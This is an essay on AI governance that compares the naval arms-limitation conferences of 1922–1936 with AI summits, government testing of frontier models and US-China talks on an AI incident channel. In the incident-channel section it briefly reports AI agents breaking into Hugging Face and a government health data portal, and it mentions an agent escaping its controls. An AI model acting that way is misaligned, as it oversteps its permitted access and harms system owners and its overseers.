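The joint exercises mostly used models that anyone could download. An institute needs the company's permission to test the most advanced models before release. In late 2024 the American and British institutes examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. According to NIST, they had access to o1 for only "a limited period". They ran separate but complementary tests and gave their findings to the company.

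*First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that Britain seemed reluctant to make such testing compulsory. Access to models was still uneven in 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos that April and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities, the British institute was the only non-American government body to receive it for safety testing. It published findings six days later. The institutes in Canada, Japan and elsewhere had to rely on what others told them.

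The American government has been arranging its own access to AI models. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. The government can also cut off foreigners' access, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A foreign institute may therefore need the American government's permission to test a model, as well as the company's.

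The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely "entirely" on tests by AI companies or by evaluators they choose. This slightly overstates the case, given what the British institute has found, but the companies do decide when most testers can start.

China's absence limits the Network more than anything else. The members tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institute taking part, and CAISI's aim of countering authoritarian influence makes an invitation unlikely. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI, which could mean a second set of tests. Any American exchange with China on testing would have to take place outside the Network.

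Britain's AI Security Institute can still learn about Chinese models that companies release for download. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such testing is useful, but it resembles watching a foreign ship after its launch. The British still don't know what Chinese companies are training, or what Beijing would stop them from releasing.

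### Experts with nothing to lose

The naval powers needed standard displacement because they had agreed to limit tonnage. The Network has been developing common measures even though its members have not agreed to any limit. If all ten institutes found that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, one government might ban it, another might ask the company for a fix and a third might do nothing, all without breaking a promise to the others.

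Cooperation is easier without a limit. Singapore's scientists had no reason to defend a maths score of 89.9 per cent, so they could look for the mistake and correct it. The delegates at Geneva in 1927 likewise agreed on destroyer sizes but not on cruisers. The institutes' success so far is good evidence that experts can remove accidental differences, but weaker evidence that they could settle a dispute in which one of their countries would have to give something up.

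Under the imaginary limit of 80 per cent on the reading test, a government that wanted to protect its own company could insist on basic instructions, which would keep Llama below the limit. Its scientists could defend that choice honestly, because most people use basic instructions. A government whose companies were behind could argue just as honestly for careful prompting. National interests would then appear as a disagreement about method, as they did when British and American officers argued over whether to measure cruiser fleets by number or by tonnage.

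The Network already shows small signs of national preference. Its guidance builds on an American draft, written by NIST, though the other members may have used it simply because it was good. CAISI has also promised to keep advocating American interests in the group. The 2024 exercise used both Britain's testing software, Inspect, and Singapore's, Moonshot, so neither country had to give up its own.

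After the 2024 exercise, the institutes discussed registering the details of a test before running it. Governments would find it harder to choose a method that suited them if they agreed on the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring before they knew which company's model would fail. The naval delegates of 1930 did the reverse, choosing a cruiser yardstick to fit the result. This worked because both governments already wanted equality.

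## Can talks between the United States and China do what the summits have not?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. No AI summit has produced such a specific agreement between the two, and the network of AI institutes has never included China. But officials in both countries need to know when to use the channel, and by 4 December neither government appeared to have said publicly what would count as an incident or whether the channel was working.

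Washington and Beijing often describe the same meeting differently, so points that appear in both accounts need to be separated from those that only one side claims.

| Meeting | What both governments stated | What only one side claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | They discussed the risks of AI | Each reported its own complaints about the other |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing of importance |
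| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A dialogue on AI, an incident channel and another session in November | The United States: both will call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | The two countries can work together on AI safety | The United States: humans must be involved in military decisions |

### From Geneva to Washington

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva a week before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and the delegations issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. The two governments held no second round before President Biden left office.

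When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It probably required little change, since neither government was known to be planning to give up that control, and it did not cover AI that detects an incoming attack or advises the person deciding. Still, each government could see that the other had published the commitment, which makes it the nearest thing to a shared expectation that the talks have produced.

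Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials think such talks could show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. Beijing presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States.

The talks then became part of the trade negotiations, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both. China's commerce ministry said the two men held the first session of the AI dialogue during trade consultations on 20–23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, instead described the session planned for November as the first. The White House spoke of the "next exchange", which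 fits the Chinese version better.

Putting Bessent and He in charge helps because both can speak for their presidents, but it means a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop the safety talks too. This is a realistic worry, since China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

The two governments published their accounts of the September agreement a day apart, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts match almost word for word on the dialogue and the channel but differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*,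 and China kept using "AI".

The name matters little, but the episode shows the risk of relying on one side's account. Trump also wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi himself spoke at the White House about managing AI and keeping it under human control.

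### How an incident channel would work

Most of the public detail comes from outside experts, so it describes what the governments might build and not what they have agreed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained the basic requirements in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*. With the advice of the other experts in that article, the procedure might look like this:

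1. A company discovers that one of its systems has done something dangerous and reports it to its own government.
2. Technical staff in that government decide whether the incident passes a threshold that both countries have agreed.
3. If it does, they alert their counterparts in the other country.
4. If the incident affects something like the command of nuclear weapons, the message goes quickly to both leaders.

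The threshold is the hardest part to settle. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Whether the incidents of 2026 count depends on which threshold is used. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That would count under Triolo's rule, but probably not under Chan's unless the damage was serious. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Under Triolo's rule, Washington would not have to tell Beijing about that breach, because the portal was in neither country.

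Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what each side would have to include in a notification. A useful warning might explain how an agent escaped its controls, but that explanation might also help a rival copy the agent or attack the company that made it. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two governments protect such information.

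The channel's main purpose would be to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Chinese officials at first see a 30 per cent chance that Washington did it on purpose. Suppose also that Washington would call after 90 per cent of the accidents it knew about, and after 30 per cent of its deliberate attacks, to pass them off as accidents.

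Of 200 such incidents, 140 would be accidents and 60 would be attacks. If American companies reported every accident to their government, the government would call China after 126 of the accidents and 18 of the attacks. A Chinese official who received a call could put the chance of an attack at 18 in 144, or about 13 per cent. If the companies reported only half of their accidents, the official would learn much less.

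| What the American government does | Chance of an attack if companies report every accident | Chance of an attack if they report half |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 13% | 22% |
| Does not call | 75% | 35% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why Triolo wants both governments to make companies report serious incidents before the channel opens. They also show that silence becomes more alarming as the channel works better, so a call that fails to get through could look like proof of an attack. If Chinese officials believed that American companies reported every incident when they reported only half, they would put the chance of an attack at 75 per cent after a silence, when the right figure was 35. Each government therefore needs to know how good the other's reporting is.

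Talks also require each government to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined a call from the American defence secretary.

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them. This would partly make up for China's absence from the network of AI institutes. He also confirmed the agreement to set up a direct channel, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was operational.

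### What the presidents agreed at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for the technology to "always" remain under human control. Xinhua reported no agreement on military AI.

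Bessent announced one the next day. He told the American broadcaster CNBC that it was among the main achievements of the trip, in remarks that Reuters reported and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carried. He described it in three ways:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
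- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

Suppose a general orders an air campaign and an AI system then chooses each target on its own. That would satisfy Bessent's narrowest version of the rule, because a human launched the operation, but break his broadest, because no human took part in the decisions about targets. So even if Bessent reported the conversation faithfully, it is hard to say what China is supposed to have accepted. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

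The claim is plausible, since China accepted a similar sentence about nuclear weapons in Lima and Xi has repeatedly asked for human control. He and Trump may well have agreed in conversation. But Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific commitment, much as the White House did with "super intelligence". Both countries had declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI in Spain nine months earlier. Other governments would be unwise to rely on the agreement until Beijing confirms it.

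The presidents could put a joint position in writing when they wanted to. On the same day, they and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that the two countries could establish AI safeguards together. He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins."

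China's commerce ministry had promised another session of the AI dialogue before the end of November, but by 4 December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. The presidents' next chance to meet is the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort in Miami on 14–15 December. The State Department said on 12 November that Xi would attend, but Beijing had not yet confirmed it, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). If they meet, tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January will limit the time for AI.

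### New chip limits in the same week

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to use American AI chips. Earlier export controls had restricted what China could buy, so Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres abroad. Under the new rule, data centres anywhere in the world need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the department sees a high risk of diversion.

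Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* also lists an exemption for some systems that recommend products and posts on shopping and social media sites.

The rule could matter a great deal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Perfect enforcement would remove up to two-fifths of the expected supply, but enforcement is never perfect, and China would replace some of the loss with its own chips.

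China's commerce ministry replied on 17 November that if the United States persisted, China would "take countermeasures". The obvious one was to restrict exports of critical minerals. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology restrictions and China kept exporting those minerals. The bargain was already under strain because American officials had complained that Chinese rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

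In a speech to the Asia-Pacific leaders on the day he met Xi, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

The safety talks can still be sincere. Rivals who expect to go on competing need a way to report accidents more than friends do, and a warning channel does not require either side to slow down. But the chip rule limits what the talks can achieve. A Chinese official deciding whether to describe a weakness in a Chinese model would know that Washington was trying to keep that model's developer short of chips. Bessent said in his CNBC interview that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which did little to encourage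 sharing.

### Why 1929 was easier

Hoover and MacDonald also narrowed a dispute between two powers before a wider conference, and each delayed building some of his country's cruisers while they talked. In November 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions just before the presidents met, and China threatened to respond.

Britain and the United States were rivals in 1929 but not strategic enemies. Their navies planned for war with each other, but few politicians expected to use the plans. American and Chinese planners have to take war over Taiwan seriously, and Xi raised the island again at Shenzhen. A British government that misjudged the American fleet risked losing prestige, while a mistake about Chinese or American military AI could do far more harm. The higher stakes make an understanding more valuable, but they also make each side more reluctant to reveal anything.

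The naval negotiators also had a quantity to bargain over. Once they were only three heavy cruisers apart, it was clear what splitting the difference would mean. The American and Chinese positions on human control have no such midpoint. Computing power comes closest to tonnage, because officials can count chips and the number limits what a country can train. But Washington alone decides which chips China may buy. Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was the best on offer. The two governments do bargain over chips in return for minerals and trade concessions, but they don't bargain over what either will build with the chips.

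Private ownership adds a difficulty that the naval negotiators did not face. MacDonald could suspend work on two cruisers because they belonged to the British navy. The most advanced American AI models belong to companies, so the government would first have to find out what those companies were doing and then persuade or compel them to stop.

Finally, Hoover and MacDonald could use the London conference to turn their bargain into a treaty. Governments at the next AI summit, in June 2027, could welcome an American-Chinese agreement, but the summits have produced only declarations, and Trump has ruled out "globalist" rules.

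### Would an agreement help the summits or replace them?

The summits cannot settle much while the two leading AI powers disagree, so progress between them should make the wider meetings more useful. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a definition of a serious incident, other countries could adopt theirs instead of negotiating one among ninety governments. China's foreign ministry seems to want something like this. Its spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance while asking for the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

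Washington may prefer to leave other countries out. At his press conference, Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, thinks the Americans want the two countries to manage the risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological lead. If he is right, the summits would have little left to decide except training, energy use and access for poorer countries. Yet Australia, which has already suffered an AI break-in, is not part of the new channel.

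The naval record partly supports both sides. The talks of 1929 made the London treaty possible, but the Anglo-French bargain of 1928 angered the Americans, who had no part in it and whose cruisers it would have restricted. An American-Chinese warning system would not restrict anyone else, so other governments have less reason to object to it. They would have more cause to object if the two powers went on to decide who may buy chips or use the best models.

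For now, the summits have little to adopt from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, VOA reported. He still thought talking could help both governments understand the risks. Whether other countries benefit will depend largely on what the two governments publish. They could keep the technical details of each incident secret and still publish the threshold for reporting one, which other governments could then copy.

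## Which features of the naval conferences could the AI summits use?

The five naval powers that signed the Washington treaty in 1922 also agreed when they would have to meet again. Governments leaving an AI summit know only who has offered to host the next one. The summits could copy the naval rules for calling meetings fairly easily, because governments could adopt them without limiting any AI system. The treaty's limits on battleships would be much harder to adapt, because software differs from battleships in important ways.

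### How the treaties called the next conference

The Washington treaty, as printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, required a new conference in four situations:

1. After eight years, the United States had to arrange one to consider whether technical and scientific developments called for changes.
2. A party could request one if it believed that a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security.
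3. If a party gave notice that it was ending the treaty, all of them had to meet within a year.
4. If a party suspended its obligations during a war, all of them had to meet when the fighting ended.

The treaty took effect in August 1923, so the eight years would end in August 1931. Navies could begin replacing their battleships that November. Governments were therefore due to meet shortly before they had to commit the money, while new rules could still save them some of it. But they dealt with the replacements early, at the London conference in 1930.

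A government could request a conference if it judged that its security had suffered. The others then had to meet, but amendments needed everyone's consent. None of the three later conferences met on these grounds.

The rule on termination was used. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, so the parties had to meet by 29 December 1935. The London treaty of 1930 separately required a conference in 1935, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. The conference opened on 9 December. Japan had already announced that it was leaving, but it still had to explain its decision to the other parties in person.

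The 1930 treaty also stated that nothing in it would "prejudice the attitude" of any party at the next conference. Japan could therefore accept a limit of 60 per cent of American heavy cruiser tonnage without agreeing to it permanently. This probably made the treaty easier to sign, but it also allowed every party to reopen every question five years later.

The 1936 treaty set out a more cautious procedure. Under its final clauses, also held by the National Library of New Zealand, Britain would consult the other parties through diplomats in the last three months of 1940. A conference would follow in 1941 unless those consultations showed that this was undesirable or impracticable. Governments could thus find out whether they were close to agreement before committing to a public meeting. The war prevented anyone from trying this.

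### Who benefits from a fixed date

A fixed date is useful after a quarrel, when neither side wants to look weak by asking for a meeting. After Britain and the United States failed to agree at Geneva in 1927, they still had a review scheduled for 1931. The conference due in 1935 gave Britain a reason to begin talks in 1934, even though Japan's demands were already discouraging.

Opponents of the limits could use the same calendar. Japan's limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines ran out at the end of 1936, as did the pause in battleship building, which covered 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The last day of 1936 was also the earliest date on which anyone could end the Washington treaty. Japanese officers who wanted to be rid of every limit could therefore concentrate on a single date, when supporters would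 have to defend all the limits at once.

The treaties allowed Japan to decide after 1934, since later notice would only have delayed the end of the Washington treaty. The pressure to decide that year was political, because the officers presumably wanted the government to commit itself before the conference opened. Their petition of June 1934 fits this explanation, but the American building programme had given them another reason to act that spring.

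Another weakness of the termination clause was that it ended the treaty for all five parties when any one of them gave notice. If the treaty had stayed in force for the others, Britain and the United States would probably not have kept their battleship limits for long while Japan built freely, but they could have started from an existing treaty instead of negotiating a new one. An AI agreement could stay in force for the governments that remain.

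The AI summits have used a deadline too. At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites a civil society tracker in which six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Governments had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the same summit, but the Paris statement contained none. The deadline worked better for the companies, perhaps because each had promised a specific document and outsiders could check whether it existed.

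### Hosts who volunteer

The AI summits have no rule for choosing a host. Switzerland volunteered in June 2025, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). By January 2026 it had secured the money but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, as NDTV Profit's *Switzerland To Host 2027 Edition Of AI Global Summit* (2026) reported. President Guy Parmelin then announced in New Delhi that Switzerland was ready.

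The United Arab Emirates says it will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the 2028 one, according to SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition* (2026). The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* called these roles unconfirmed. Swissinfo reported that Parmelin spoke of the Emirates as the 2028 host, so the doubt is mainly about who is in charge at Geneva. The Swiss announcements of August 2026 mention no co-chair. At the naval conferences, it was clear who was in charge.

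The United Nations has a more regular arrangement. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a secretariat drawn from four UN bodies and will next meet in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). A 40-member scientific panel is to report to it every year. But the United States voted against the panel, so better organisation has not brought American support.

### What Switzerland plans

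The Geneva summit will take place on 21–22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are prosperity and progress for all through AI, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says the framework is meant to leave room for new developments. That is sensible ten months ahead, but the framework is so broad that almost any government could claim its own policy fits.

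The federal department responsible for communications is leading the preparations. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will coordinate them. CERN depends on many governments paying for shared equipment over decades, so she knows more than most scientists about keeping countries committed. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results.

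Switzerland is also organising a series of events before the summit, called "Road to Geneva", open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Two Swiss groups, ICT4Peace and GenAI Zürich, have already held a roundtable and collected 55 written submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. This is more public preparation than the naval powers attempted. But Hoover and MacDonald prepared for the 1930 London conference by bargaining over cruisers, whereas a consultation can collect good ideas without revealing what the United States or China would accept.

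NDTV reported that the Swiss minister Albert Rosti wants to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue. Switzerland has not yet published a proposal for those processes, but researchers have offered it several.

### Proposals for a more formal series

In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) argued that the summits could no longer be improvised. Lucia Velasco is an economist at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the senior author, Robert Trager, is its co-director. The thirty authors include Chinese scholars, two Google DeepMind employees and Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's preparations for Bletchley. They do not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

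| Feature | Proposal of January 2025 | Practice in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One track for governing advanced AI, another for its public benefits | Each host chooses |
| Participants | Leading AI countries and companies in the first track, many more countries in the second | Each host invites |
| Host | Leading countries bid, regions take turns, and members decide two years ahead | Countries volunteer |
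| Agenda | Three successive hosts and a committee plan several years together | Each host decides |
| Secretariat | A small team stays on from one summit to the next | Each host makes its own arrangements |
| Frequency | A summit every year, with smaller technical meetings in between | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva |

The first track might consist of fifteen countries and the European Union, including the United States, China, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates. Velasco and colleagues suggest choosing members by criteria such as how capable they are in AI and whether they are home to leading companies. Companies could be full participants or observers.

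Switzerland is not on their list, which they describe as provisional, so under their rules it could not have bid to host in 2027. Yet Geneva is among the most neutral places to meet, and they recommend neutral venues because these make it easier for the major AI powers to attend.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (July 2026), Velasco, Schuler and colleagues welcomed the wider participation and the announcement of hosts up to 2028, but found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat. They again argued for two tracks and warned against letting the growing public event crowd out work on frontier AI.

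### The proposals against the naval record

The naval record best supports the two tracks, because the Washington Conference worked roughly this way. Nine states discussed the Asia-Pacific, but only five bargained over warships. In 1924 the League of Nations tried to extend the limits with seventeen governments, and the attempt failed quickly. Chatham House reached a similar conclusion about the New Delhi summit and recommended working out solutions in smaller settings, then using the large gatherings to spread them.

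A small group can still fail, as three governments did at Geneva in 1927. It can also cause resentment if it restricts countries that aren't taking part, as the Anglo-French bargain of 1928 did. The first track would therefore be safest if its members limited only themselves.

The naval record also gives good support for interim meetings, since private talks in 1929 prepared the way for the London treaty. The talks of 1934 were long and detailed, but their effect was limited because Japan's government had already settled its policy.

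The 1930 treaty fixed the purpose of the next conference, which was to frame a replacement treaty, so Britain could not have turned it into a conference on merchant shipping. France, by contrast, was able to move the Paris AI summit away from safety. If a committee of three hosts had set the agenda, it would probably not have prevented this, because the three would have been the Seoul hosts, France and India, and both France and India preferred a wider agenda. A committee of leading countries would have included the new American administration, which did not want to discuss safety either.

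Velasco and colleagues recognise that hosts work hard on a summit partly because they can shape it, and that too many rules might weaken the political will that keeps the series going. They would let the host control the second track and keep the final decision on what its summit produces. With that power, France could still have left out the thresholds.

The naval conferences offer little evidence for a permanent secretariat, because they never had one. The United States kept the Washington treaty and passed on notices, and diplomats handled the other work. The 1930 treaty still included the destroyer limits from the failed Geneva conference. The AI summits need record-keeping more, because their promises are vague and their hosts change. A small staff could at least have shown ministers at Paris the unfinished Seoul work on thresholds and asked what had happened to it.

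The choice of host may matter more than the proposals suggest. Both successful naval treaties before 1936 came from conferences in the capitals of major naval powers, while the conference in neutral Geneva failed. The cruiser dispute would probably have made that conference fail anywhere. But the United States, as host at Washington, could offer to scrap its own ships, and Switzerland has no comparable AI company to restrain. For the Geneva summit to open with an offer like Hughes's, Switzerland will have to persuade another government to make it.

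The most useful naval rule to add may be the right to request a meeting, which Velasco and colleagues did not include. If Australia had held this right when it discovered that an OpenAI agent had breached its health data portal, it could have called the leading AI countries together within weeks instead of waiting for June 2027. The others would have had to listen and answer questions, but no country would have had to accept a new rule.

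If ninety governments had this right, they could call far too many meetings, so calling one might require support from, for instance, three members of the first track. But smaller countries might hesitate to sign a complaint about the United States or China.

A duty to meet after a country leaves a treaty is harder to transfer, because a declaration has no members who can leave. A weaker version might work, in which a government that refused to sign a declaration agreed to explain its reasons to the others within a few months. After Paris, Britain could then have explained what it meant by "practical clarity", and the United States could have given a reason for its refusal.

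### Earlier uses of the comparison

No published study appears to compare the naval conferences and the AI summits directly, but writers on arms control have used the naval treaties for related purposes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth used past attempts to limit weapons, including warships, to examine when limits on military AI might succeed. They thought a ban on all military AI was unlikely to work but that governments might agree to limit some specific uses.

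Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of arms control depends on whether states want a limit and whether it is feasible. States are more willing to give up a weapon that seems horrible and has little military value. A limit is more feasible if everyone understands it, can comply with it and can check that others do, and if only a few states need to agree. The Washington treaty did well on most of these points, even though battleships were valuable and nobody found them especially horrible. Scharre and Lamberth were writing about military AI, which the summits exclude, so their conclusions apply to the summits only indirectly.

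John D. Maurer and John H. Maurer have drawn naval lessons for arms control today. In his own work, John D. Maurer stresses that governments also use arms control agreements to gain an advantage over rivals. This warning is useful for AI because the United States might sincerely support a limit on dangerous models and still prefer one that left American companies ahead. China would look for that motive even if it was absent.

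Such lessons carry over only as far as AI resembles warships, and there are at least five large differences.

### Visible ships and copyable software

A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so foreign observers usually knew it existed even if they got its size wrong. A trained AI model is a set of files that someone with access can copy in hours. Once a company releases it for download, nobody can count the copies.

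This rules out a direct equivalent of Hughes's offer. If the United States broke up a battleship, Japan could be fairly sure that the ship would not return to service. But if an American company announced that it had deleted a dangerous model, Chinese officials would have no good way to check that it had not kept a copy. A limit on chips and data centres, which are easier to find than copies of a model, would be closer to a naval limit.

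Governments have more to learn from a meeting about AI than from one about battleships because they can see less for themselves, but they have less reason to believe what they hear. On balance, this makes AI meetings less useful for agreeing on limits but more useful for technical work. Institutes in several countries can test copies of the same model, whereas a navy would not have let its rivals test its battleships.

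### Three years or three months

Naval conferences could be years apart because fleets changed slowly. After the Paris summit, De Zoete argued in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* that AI summits should be held every six months, because companies now released new models quarterly and twelve months was too long to wait. He had just co-written the memo that recommended annual summits with technical meetings in between.

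The gaps between AI summits have grown longer each time. One way to compare them with the gaps between naval conferences is to count how many new products fit into each, assuming a battleship takes three years to build and AI releases come three months apart.

| Between | Months | New products that fit in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and Geneva | 64 | 1.8 |
| Geneva and London | 30 | 0.8 |
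| London (1930) and London (1935) | 68 | 1.9 |
| Bletchley Park and Seoul | 7 | 2.2 |
| Seoul and Paris | 9 | 2.9 |
| Paris and New Delhi | 12 | 4.1 |
| New Delhi and Geneva | 16 | 5.3 |

The earliest AI figures in the table are probably too high, because companies released models less often in 2023. The table also doesn't account for a navy's ability to build several ships at once. Still, governments would have to hold an AI summit about every six months to match the longest naval gap, which is the interval de Zoete proposed.

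Heads of government are unlikely to meet that often, and smaller countries would not have the resources to prepare. It would be better for governments to exchange information between summits, as the 1936 naval treaty required. Countries had to give four months' notice before laying a new keel, about a ninth of the time it took to build a battleship. A ninth of a three-month release cycle for AI models is ten days, which would be enough to warn other governments but hardly enough for them to test the model.

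Rapid change in AI makes summits less useful for settling anything about particular systems. They are still reasonably well suited to agreeing on procedures, such as who must notify whom, because these can stay the same while the models change. An eight-year review like the one in the Washington treaty would be far too slow. A review planned in 2018 would have fallen due in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT was released.

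### Five powers or ninety

Each pair of governments in a negotiation may have its own dispute, and *n* governments form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three naval powers formed 3 pairs, and five formed 10. The sixteen members proposed for the first track would form 120, and the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration form 4,005.

Most of these pairs have nothing to fight about, and the one between the United States and China matters more than thousands of others. But a large meeting gives every government a chance to object or ask for an extra paragraph, which is one reason the texts become vague. A large attendance therefore makes a summit worse at bargaining but better at spreading an arrangement that a few countries have already worked out, because many governments can adopt it at once without separate negotiations.

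The naval powers also had an easier task because hardly any other country could build a modern battleship, so an agreement among five countries covered nearly all of those ships. AI capability is also concentrated, but companies in several countries give away capable models. A first track limited to the present leaders might miss the next one, so its membership would need regular review, as Velasco and colleagues recommend.

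### Private shipyards and private laboratories

The fleets belonged to governments, unlike the leading AI models, but private companies also built warships, sometimes for foreign customers. The Washington treaty dealt with these companies in three ways:

- No private yard in a member country could build an outsider a warship larger or more heavily armed than the members allowed themselves.
- If a yard took an order for a foreign warship, its government had to tell the other members promptly when the parties signed the contract and when work began.
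- No member could sell or give away a warship that might join a foreign navy.

Delegates made each government answerable for companies on its territory without inviting the companies to sign. A similar AI agreement might require governments to report when a company in their country starts training a model above a certain size, including one for a foreign customer. Governments would need domestic laws requiring companies to tell them. The ban on transfers would be much harder to copy, since a company that offers a model for download has transferred it to everyone.

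Because AI companies are privately owned, a meeting of governments is less useful if the governments cannot speak for them. Inviting the companies would help, because they know what they are building, but they would also help to shape the rules that apply to them. At Geneva, a lobbyist posing as a journalist caused trouble for the naval powers. Two Google DeepMind employees helped write the 2025 memo, and their company would presumably attend. Their involvement does not make the recommendation wrong, but observer status for the companies seems safer.

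### Limits and principles

If a summit set numerical limits, the next one would have to decide whether to renew, change or abandon them, as the naval powers had to in 1935. The governments meeting in Geneva in 2027 will have statements in favour of trustworthy AI, which need no renewal. The host can therefore choose a new subject, and an old one can lapse unnoticed.

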